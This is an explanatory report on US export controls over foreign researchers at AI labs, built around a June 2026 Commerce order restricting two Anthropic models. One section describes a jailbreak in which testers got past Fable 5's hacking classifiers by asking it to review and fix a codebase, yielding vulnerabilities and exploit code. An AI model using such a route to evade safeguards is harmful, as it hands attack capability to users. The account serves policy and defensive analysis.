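# Government restrictions on foreign researchers at AI labs, and whether they spread across frontier developers

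## Who counts as a foreign researcher, and when is using a model an export?

Export controls require a company to get government permission before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. In the United States, they also cover some exchanges inside the country, so showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague in California may legally count as an export. Aircraft makers and chip firms have worked under that rule for decades. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department applied it to artificial intelligence when it told Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to get a license before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use its two strongest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The department lifted the requirement 18 days later.

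Frontier developers, often called labs, are companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the strongest level of their time. They hire researchers from all over the world, so the order raised the possibility that they would start sorting staff by nationality. The practical effect would depend on a few definitions in the export rules and on what researchers handle in their work.

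### What a lab's staff can reach

Most people use a model as a product. They type a request, called a prompt, into a website or app, or their employer's software sends it through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. The model runs on computers the developer controls, and the user receives only the answer.

Staff can use the same product, but many also work with unreleased internal models, which Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes as typically more capable and less constrained than the public version. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 show what "less constrained" can mean. They are the same underlying model, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards, and gave a smaller group Mythos 5 with some of those safeguards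 lifted.

Some employees also run evaluations, which are pre-release tests of what a model can do. A test of whether a model can help someone build a chemical weapon may produce usable instructions, and whoever runs the test will read them.

Source code is the human-readable instructions that programmers write, while model weights are numbers set during training. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) describes the process. Developers first design the model's architecture, an arrangement of mathematical operations, and write it into code. At that point the model produces little but noise. They then feed it large quantities of data while an algorithm adjusts the weights, millions or billions of numbers that make some operations count for more than others. The weights are so valuable because outsiders can often find or reconstruct the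 architecture and supporting code, which may be much easier than training a new set of weights.

A person who holds the weights and has enough computing power can run the model without the developer, retrain it and remove its safeguards. A remote user can do none of this and, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code. The developer can also record what remote users ask and cut off their access. Anthropic cut off access late on June 12 by disabling both models for every user in the world. It could not have recalled copies of the weights in the same way.

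Not everyone in a lab has access to everything. Just Security refers to "the few" who could move raw model weights, but gives no number for any company.

### Licenses, deemed exports and is-informed letters

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. In the EAR, "technology" means the information needed to develop, produce or use something, such as a design drawing or a manufacturing process. Everything in the United States is in principle subject to the EAR unless an exclusion applies, but that alone does not mean anyone needs a license.

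An export license is permission from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a specified export. Whether a company needs one depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. For example, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS rule that took effect in November, requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. That requirement does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files certain reports, so two data centers in São Paulo with different owners may face different rules.

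The November rule also deleted the entry for AI model weights from BIS's list of controlled items, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS had created that entry in January 2025 and never enforced it. Even if it had, companies based in a group of favored countries would have needed no license to share weights with their own permanent, regular employees, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* includes the United States among those countries. On that account, a Chinese citizen with a permanent job at a US lab could have worked with the weights without a license.

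A deemed export is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, according to the *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS treats the release as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A conversation can count as a release, and so can letting the person look at an item, if that reveals the technology. *Deemed Export*, a guidance page from the New Mexico Consortium, a research organization, gives the example that sharing the technology behind infrared cameras with a Chinese national in the United States may count as exporting it to China.

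The employer needs a license only if it would need one to send the same technology to the person's home country. The EAR does not regulate hiring, according to the *Deemed Export FAQs* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). An aircraft-engine maker may employ an Indian engineer without asking BIS, but it may need a license before it shows her the drawings for a turbine blade. BIS justifies the rule by saying that nothing passes on design know-how as effectively as working side by side in a laboratory or on a production floor. Each license application covers one foreign person and includes a résumé, and the employer must keep that person away from the controlled work until BIS decides.

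BIS can also create a license requirement without publishing a rule, by notifying one company in an is-informed letter that it now needs a license for a stated export. Suppose a trading house in Dubai orders ordinary chips from a chipmaker that does not know the buyer is acting for a Chinese military-intelligence service. If BIS knows, it can write to the chipmaker, which then needs a license for the sale. A competitor that has received no letter can carry on as before. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was a letter of this kind, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains, except that it covered every destination and every foreign person.

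When, then, is using a model an export? The answer differs with what the employee touches:

- Showing a foreign colleague source code that is subject to the EAR is a deemed export, because BIS names source code in the definition. Object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, falls outside it.
- Giving a foreign colleague the weights is probably a release of technology, in the view of Harvard Law Review.
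- Letting a foreign colleague prompt a model remotely is the disputed case. BIS had long taken the position that remote use of software is not an export, and the June letter took the opposite one.
- A model's answer may itself be controlled technology, for example if it sets out how to make a controlled part. Just Security argues that access can then raise an export question even where nobody controls the model.

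### "Foreign person" and "foreign national"

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident (a green-card holder) or a "protected individual" under immigration law, such as a refugee or someone with asylum. The term also covers foreign governments and companies incorporated abroad.

In everyday English, a foreign national is anyone who is not a citizen of the country in question. That includes a green-card holder, who is not a "foreign person" under the EAR. BIS treats the two terms as synonyms within the EAR, so they differ in meaning only when people use "foreign national" in its everyday sense outside the regulation.

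Officials, Anthropic and the press used "foreign person" and "foreign national" interchangeably in June 2026. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter of June 12 required a license for any "foreign person", according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. The report and Anthropic's announcement of the order both used "foreign nationals". Lutnick's second letter, sent two weeks later and quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), used "foreign national employees". Harvard Law Review describes foreign persons as those who are not "lawful residents or citizens". Without the word "permanent", that description would wrongly exempt many people on work visas.

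A manager who read "foreign nationals" in its everyday sense would shut out green-card holders and refugees who were not foreign persons under the letter. Surveys of AI talent can cause similar confusion because they often count researchers who were born or educated abroad. Many of those people now hold US citizenship or a green card, and some may be Americans who studied abroad. Such figures therefore can't be used to determine how many employees a deemed-export rule would affect.

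Three invented employees of a US lab show how the definitions work.

Anna is a Canadian citizen who works at an AI lab in San Francisco on a work visa. She is a foreign person, so if the lab shows her controlled source code, it makes a deemed export to Canada. The lab needs a license only if it would need one to send that code to Canada. The same would be true if Anna had been born in China and later become Canadian, because the Bureau of Industry and Security looks to a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Its guidance uses almost this example.

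Julien, who works at the lab, is a French citizen with a green card. His friends and most journalists would call him a foreign national, but he is not a "foreign person" under US export rules, so the lab can show him its code in San Francisco without exporting anything. Carrying the code to Paris on a laptop would be an actual export, even for a US citizen, because the code would leave the country.

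Wei is a Chinese citizen in the lab's London office. Sending the code from San Francisco to London is an export to the United Kingdom. Then showing it to Wei there is a deemed reexport, a release of US technology abroad to a citizen of a third country. If Wei has only a British work visa, the reexport is to China. If he has permanent residency in Britain, BIS's guidance treats it as a release to the United Kingdom.

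Even with only a work visa, Wei may not need a license. BIS exempts some releases by employers outside the United States to their permanent, regular employees. The employer must have authority to hold the technology and effective procedures to stop it from reaching unauthorized recipients. It must also meet one of several further conditions, such as Wei holding a British security clearance, or the employer screening him for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS states that nationality alone does not prohibit access here, but it presumes a risk if the employee has such contacts. These include regular travel to the country and continuing contact with its nationals, which, read literally, could include a weekly call to Wei's parents.

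The exemption covers only releases by an entity outside the United States. If Wei transferred to San Francisco, his new employer could not use the exemption and would need a license to show him anything that requires a license to send to China.

The June letter removed most of these distinctions. Anna, who is Canadian, and Wei, who is Chinese, both needed a license to use Mythos 5. Julien did not need one in San Francisco, but he might have needed one in Paris, since the letter also covered exports to any destination. All three lost access anyway, because Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality and switched the models off for everyone.

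### Customers, all staff, or staff by nationality

News reports about "restricted access" to AI models often run together measures that affect quite different people.

A limit on customers controls which outside people or organizations may use a model. On June 26, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Organizations not on the list had to wait, whether they were American or foreign. The list did not apply to OpenAI's own engineers.

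Some security rules apply to all staff, regardless of citizenship. For example, a lab may store its weights where very few people can copy them, or log every prompt that employees send to an internal model. These rules are meant to stop insiders, including US citizens, from misusing their authorized access.

A nationality limit restricts staff according to their citizenship or immigration status. The long-standing example is the deemed-export rule, which companies manage with technology control plans, written rules on which employees may access controlled technology. If a lab refuses a foreign researcher but would not refuse a US citizen in the same job with the same record, it is applying a nationality limit.

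The June 12 letter limited customers and also limited staff by nationality. Lutnick's second letter, on June 26, separated the two limits for Mythos 5. It allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use the model, along with a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, but kept the controls in place for all other organizations. This was a large change for a Canadian researcher at Anthropic, although most customers would have noticed nothing.

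Personnel vetting, which means checking a person's background, contacts and conduct, is harder to classify. Just Security suggests that for the most sensitive roles labs adapt the government's security-clearance guidelines, which weigh "foreign influence" and "foreign preference" among other factors. A lab could apply the same check to every employee and still turn away more of those with family abroad. Whether such a general security rule works as a nationality limit depends on whom the lab refuses, which can't be determined from the written policy alone.

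## What did the June 2026 order to Anthropic require, and how did it end?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was available to the public and, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, had the highest score of any model at the time on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions. Mythos 5 went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a program in which selected organizations use Anthropic's models to find and fix weaknesses in their own software.

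Fable 5's extra safeguards included classifiers, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as smaller AI systems that check a conversation and block the answer if the user seems to want help with hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got past them would usually receive help only with routine security work.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behavior, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviors. Anthropic warned at the launch that people would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually.

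Some officials already distrusted Anthropic's choice of partners. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), a Fortune account drawn from more than half a dozen people involved, cites Washington Post reporting on events that spring. The government had approved 111 organizations for access to an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials thought might have links to China. Anthropic quickly complied when the government asked it to cut off a telecommunications firm, according to a person close to the company. Before Fable 5 came out, the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls.

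People on Anthropic's side say the government nevertheless let the release go ahead. One told Axios that the company had notified officials several times and heard no objection. Another told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it.

### How Amazon's finding reached the government

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and supplies much of its computing power. Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 that week found a way to make it identify several software vulnerabilities. For one of these, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic says the technique essentially involves asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Such requests are hard to police because they could come from a programmer repairing her own software or an attacker studying someone else's.

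Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, according to Herrera and Nolan. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy told Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's strongest models.

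Their account of the calls relies on two sources familiar with Amazon. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) makes the approach sound more deliberate. In that version, Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report on the jailbreak, and at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

### The letter of June 12

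An official told Axios that the government spent hours early Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. A source at Anthropic said the company was told on a 1 p.m. Eastern call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. He told Anthropic to apply for an "individually-validated license" before it exported, reexported or transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Cyber Security News (2026), in *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*, lists what this covered:

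- sending a model out of the United States
- sending it from one foreign country to another
- transferring it within a foreign country
- releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States.

Anthropic had to apply through the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) online portal, and the requirement would last until BIS changed or withdrew it in another letter. If the company failed to comply, it would face "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn.

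News reports seem to conflict on whether Lutnick explained the restrictions. Reuters reported that he cited a risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. Bloomberg's report, carried by News Times, said he gave no basis for the restrictions, and Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specifics. Both accounts could be right if Lutnick named the risk, as the export rules he was using required, without giving the facts behind it. According to Bloomberg, he also did not explain why a danger from Chinese or Russian intelligence called for a license before a Canadian could use the models.

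### Why everyone lost access

The license requirement in Lutnick's letter still allowed Anthropic to serve US citizens in the United States. The letter did not tell Anthropic to shut the models down, although Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) states that the administration ordered both models "disabled worldwide".

The order took effect immediately, but Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". A Canadian student in Boston and her American roommate, for example, may both have US addresses, bank cards and internet connections. Mythos 5 had far fewer users, but an American partner with one foreign engineer on its security team presented the same problem. If Anthropic had kept the models running and guessed a user's nationality wrong, it could have faced the penalties in the letter.

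By about 10 p.m. on Friday, it had taken both models offline for everyone. Its other Claude models stayed available.

### What the order meant for Anthropic's foreign staff

The letter barred Anthropic employees who were foreign persons from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 unless the company first obtained a license. This applied whether they worked in San Francisco or London, and even if they came from an allied country. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed the same night that the order included "foreign national Anthropic employees".

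Press reports described this group too broadly. Fortune (2026) wrote of "non-citizen employees", which would include green-card holders. Axios reported an immediate effect within the company because many "foreign-born workers" needed the models, but that term can include US citizens.

In its statements of June 12 and June 30, Anthropic did not say how many employees the order covered or whether any employee had been working directly with the model weights. It also did not name the internal systems that people lost access to, which could have included coding tools, evaluations or research on the models themselves.

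This last detail matters because a control on the weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees but not ordinary users, as Rozenshtein points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, warned that this might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic's American staff kept their access. The company announced that it was removing access for "all users". If that included every employee, the order's distinction by nationality had little practical effect inside the company. But over the next two weeks Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 and measured how often the classifier blocked Amazon's technique, which would have been hard to do without running the model. Some employees therefore probably had access, and only those who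 were not foreign persons could have had it without a license. Anthropic has not explained how it divided the work, or whether it applied for licenses for any of its staff.

### The argument over the jailbreak

Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to use a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It also argued that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases.

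Anthropic also disputed the danger. When it later tested other models, several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a less capable model Anthropic already offered.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of the security firm Luta Security, and she reached a similar view. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions a normal defender would ask, and that AI models need to answer them if defenders are to keep up with attackers.

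David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the White House's lead official on AI, gave the administration's side in a post on X on June 13. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that the administration "reluctantly" imposed the controls after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused officials' request to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks denied that the controls were connected to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

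*Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (2026), a collection of commentary on the episode, quotes Sacks's argument that Fable "is Mythos with guardrails". He said that if the guardrails failed, people who should not have Mythos would get its hacking abilities. Anthropic had described Mythos as dangerous and called for its regulation, so Sacks held the company responsible for fixing any vulnerability, "big or small".

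The disagreement is about what the jailbreak unlocked. Sacks is right that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but getting past one safeguard does not necessarily unlock everything behind the others. If Fable 5 gave Amazon's researchers only what weaker public models would have given them, they had not reached the abilities that made Mythos dangerous. Anthropic's tests support that reading. Officials insisted that the capabilities were dangerous, but the press accounts do not report that they identified any that other models lacked.

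Officials also gave different accounts of what would end the restrictions. Sacks wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak. Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national-security systems, perhaps within weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible.

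Semafor reported that the order was also motivated by a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House "didn't raise Chinese access to Mythos" when it discussed the Fable jailbreak with the company, according to Tom's Hardware. If the suspicion was real, it would explain Lutnick's reference to foreign military intelligence better than Amazon's finding does. But the suspicion concerned outside access to the model, and none of these accounts includes an accusation against Anthropic's foreign employees.

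On Sunday, June 14, over 80 security executives and specialists, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, published an open letter asking Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the restrictions, Dawn reported. The next day, Cairncross joined a meeting with Anthropic's technical staff at the Commerce Department. By Tuesday, those talks had ended without a deal, according to Herrera and Nolan, although contacts continued. On June 23, a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

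### The letter of June 26

Two weeks after his first letter, Lutnick wrote in a second that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. An annex named the partners, more than 100 government agencies and companies. Both the partners and Anthropic could give the model to their own foreign employees without a license.

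The exemption did not extend to Fable 5, as Mayer Brown notes. The license requirement therefore changed as follows:

| User and model | From June 12 | From June 26 | From June 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's foreign staff, Mythos 5 | License needed | No license needed | No license needed |
| Anthropic's foreign staff, Fable 5 | License needed | License needed | No license needed |
| Named partners' foreign staff, Mythos 5 | License needed | No license needed | No license needed |
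| Named partners' foreign staff, Fable 5 | License needed | License needed | No license needed |
| Other foreign persons, either model | License needed | License needed | No license needed |

For four days, a foreign employee of Anthropic could use Mythos 5 without a license but still needed one for Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards. This difference makes more sense if officials were deciding which product to release next, and to which organizations, than if they were trying to protect the technology from Anthropic's staff. Anthropic wanted to make Fable 5 available to the general public again, and the jailbreak concerned that product's safeguards.

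### The withdrawal and its terms

Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30 after reviewing the national-security concerns. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on July 1.

By then Anthropic had added the new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Fable 5 passes those requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

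Anthropic also promised to give officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to let them test those models' safeguards before a broad release. It agreed to notify the government of serious jailbreaks, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others also began drafting a way to score jailbreaks. The proposed score depends on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it in an attack, and how easily others could find it.

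Mythos 5 remained restricted. As of June 30, only some US organizations had regained access, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access for other partners, including those abroad. This limit on customers outlasted the license requirement for foreign staff.

### What the staff exemption suggests about the order's aim

Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees before he allowed Fable 5 back on general sale. The sentence that Axios quotes from his letter does not exclude any country or require background checks. Read as written, it let a Chinese citizen at Anthropic use Mythos 5 while a Canadian hospital outside the annex still could not use Fable 5. Officials would have had little reason to exempt Anthropic's foreign researchers so early or so broadly if they had regarded them as the main danger.

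The changes that Anthropic announced support the same conclusion, because none of them restricts which employees can access a model or its weights. The classifier protects Fable 5 against its users, and the commitments cover testing, jailbreaks, research and common standards.

The June 12 letter most likely covered foreign staff because of the legal tool Lutnick chose. He required a license for every release to a foreign person, which included Anthropic's own foreign employees unless he exempted them. He may have overlooked them in the rush. He may also have wanted the broadest possible order, since officials had just failed to persuade Anthropic to take the models down, and a requirement it could not meet by cutting off only some users would have the same result.

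Some critics saw the order as punishment. Dare Obasanjo, a commentator quoted in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos*, thought export controls on so powerful a model could be reasonable, but wrote that banning foreign employees "reads more like retaliation than regulation". Rozenshtein reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order and recalled how the Pentagon had cut its own ties with the company, which gives the critics some support. The later exemption doesn't show whether they were right, because officials could have dropped the staff restriction once they had what they wanted, whatever their reason for imposing it.

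Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks". Anthropic may also have privately promised tighter internal controls in return, but this is not publicly known. Lutnick kept the power to restrict Anthropic's staff again, reserving the right in the same letter to "adjust the scope of license requirements" if circumstances changed.

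## What are the national-security arguments for restricting foreign researchers, and do they hold?

The June order probably covered Anthropic's foreign staff only as a side effect, but administration officials had already suggested barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models, according to a report by The Information cited in Just Security. Companies objected, and the June executive order on AI did not include the idea.

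People who favor restrictions argue that foreign insiders may steal a model, that China can force its citizens to help it, that the strongest models are too dangerous to share, and that there are too many foreign researchers to vet. Much of this argument comes from a dispute over the US national laboratories, the Department of Energy's research centers, which work on everything from nuclear security to AI. Senators' arguments about a government laboratory do not always apply to a company like OpenAI.

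### Theft by insiders

An employee with enough access could leave with a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and the developer could not get it back. In June 2026, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican on a committee that oversees export controls, wrote to senior officials to ask how the United States could stop China and other adversaries from stealing model weights. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes his letter and growing concern in Washington about insiders at AI companies.

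Model weights are worth protecting from both American and foreign thieves. The case for singling out foreigners is that a foreign government can recruit its own citizens more easily than Americans. It can appeal to their patriotism, offer them a senior job at home, and shelter them from US prosecutors. This argument doesn't require most foreign researchers to be disloyal, since one theft could be enough. Casiano (2026), in *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms, advocates warn*, reported in October that advocacy groups regard foreign nationals at companies such as OpenAI and Google as a national-security threat because federal oversight is lacking.

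Three recent cases show what insiders at AI companies have done, or what prosecutors and employers say they have done.

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential files to a personal account, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The files described Google's custom AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. The department's list of what he took does not include model weights. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded one of his own. He told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

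In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. The Justice Department called it the first conviction on AI-related espionage charges. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge considered the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

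Prosecutors pointed out that when Ding applied to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai, he wrote that he would help China reach an international level of computing power. But he applied in late 2023, months after he uploaded the files.

The theft convictions stood. Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. The State Department has since sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

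**Xuechen Li** was one of the first 20 or so engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and helped to train its Grok models. The company sued him in August 2025. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) states that he is a Chinese national who says he is a permanent resident of Canada. It accuses him of copying confidential files from his work laptop to his own storage on July 25, the day he received the last of about $7 million for his xAI shares, and of deleting logs and renaming files to hide it. The company also says that he admitted the copying in a handwritten document, with his lawyer present. He resigned three days after the alleged copying, having already accepted a job at OpenAI.

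A judge temporarily barred Li from working at OpenAI, and OpenAI withdrew its offer, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an account by a trade-secrets lawyer. Li's lawyer worried that parts of the order could force Li to incriminate himself in a possible criminal case, Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported. xAI also sued OpenAI, but Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit for good in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to hand over secrets or knew that he might have done so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). She did not have to decide whether Li took the files.

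On October 9, 2026, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced a single charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. OpenAI staff had found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors say cameras filmed Alfozan on several dates near the room, which he was not authorized to enter, and that security staff later found a similar recorder in a bag with his wallet and ID. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarizes these allegations from the department's press release.

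Prosecutors also allege that a member of the Saudi royal family was recruiting Alfozan over WhatsApp for a job on a new AI project in Saudi Arabia, according to a WIRED report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026). They say a Saudi military official booked a flight out of the country for Alfozan's wife. The defense says the official is her brother-in-law and that she left because of a visa problem, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report based on Wall Street Journal reporting. Alfozan pleaded not guilty on November 6 and faces up to five years in prison. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, and the government has not said whether he acted alone or for a foreign state, according to the Washington Post, quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026).

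These cases support the claim that insiders are a real danger, but they give much less support to a nationality limit. Only Ding's ended in a criminal conviction, and he seems to have been trying to get rich with a Chinese start-up. The judge's ruling on espionage does not make the theft harmless, because his plan would still have moved American technology to China, which export controls are supposed to prevent. Li was allegedly headed to an American competitor. xAI accused a second departing engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, of copying source code before he joined OpenAI, so the company's complaint was as much about Silicon Valley's job market as about China.

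A limit on "foreign persons" would also have missed Alfozan, because green-card holders are not foreign persons under the export rules. He had a green card and had lived in the United States for more than a decade when OpenAI hired him, according to the Washington Post report *An FBI arrest revives fears that U.S. tech companies are hiring spies* (Dwoskin, Duncan and colleagues, 2026). Similarly, if Li is a Canadian permanent resident and obtained that status after his Chinese citizenship, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would treat a release of technology to him as an export to Canada. Whether a limit would have excluded Ding depends on whether he had a green card, which neither the Department of Justice nor Reuters mentions.

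A limit on Chinese nationals alone would leave out still more people. In June 2026, for example, a US court sentenced an Israeli citizen working in Arizona who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal semiconductor designs, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*.

### Only the people who were caught

The number of these cases can't show whether foreign researchers are especially likely to steal, because the cases include only people who were noticed. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official, told The Wire China that Ding behaved more blatantly than people in other cases, because he went around China advertising the technology he had allegedly stolen. A more careful thief might never have come to Google's attention. If professional spies are better at hiding than Ding was, the court cases will make state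 espionage look rarer than it is.

The error could also be in the opposite direction. If security teams and the FBI watch Chinese employees more closely than others, they will catch a larger share of the Chinese thieves than of the American ones. Employers may also handle some thefts privately, particularly if the thief went to a competitor and the company doesn't want to discuss its security in court.

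Even a company that knows who took its files may not find out what happened to them. Beck Reed Riden points out that a frontier model depends on millions of lines of code, and its own developers cannot fully explain how it works. An outsider who suspects that a rival's new model contains stolen methods therefore has little evidence to work with.

To compare theft rates by nationality, one would need to know how many people of each nationality had similar access and how many of them stole something. Labs do not publish the access figures, and nobody knows how many people have stolen from them.

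### A worked example with 1,000 employees

Some arithmetic still helps, because it shows what a supporter of restrictions has to assume. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees: 100 Chinese citizens without green cards, 150 other foreign persons, 150 green-card holders and 600 US citizens. Each group contains one insider who would steal the lab's secrets if they could. A Chinese citizen without a green card is then six times as likely as a US citizen to be an insider, an assumption that is generous to supporters of a ban.

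| Whom the lab bans | Harmless people excluded | Insiders stopped | Harmless people excluded per insider stopped | Insiders missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizens without green cards | 99 | 1 | 99 | 3 |
| All foreign persons | 248 | 2 | 124 | 2 |
| Everyone who is not a US citizen | 397 | 3 | about 132 | 1 |

If the lab bans all foreign persons, it loses a quarter of its staff and still employs two of its four insiders, a green-card holder and an American.

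The number of harmless people a ban excludes for each insider it stops depends only on the share of insiders in the banned group. If that share is *p*, the number is (1 − *p*)/*p*. The lab would exclude 19 harmless people per insider if one in 20 banned employees were an insider, and 999 if one in 1,000 were. If the American employees were more trustworthy, the ban would miss fewer insiders, but this ratio would not change.

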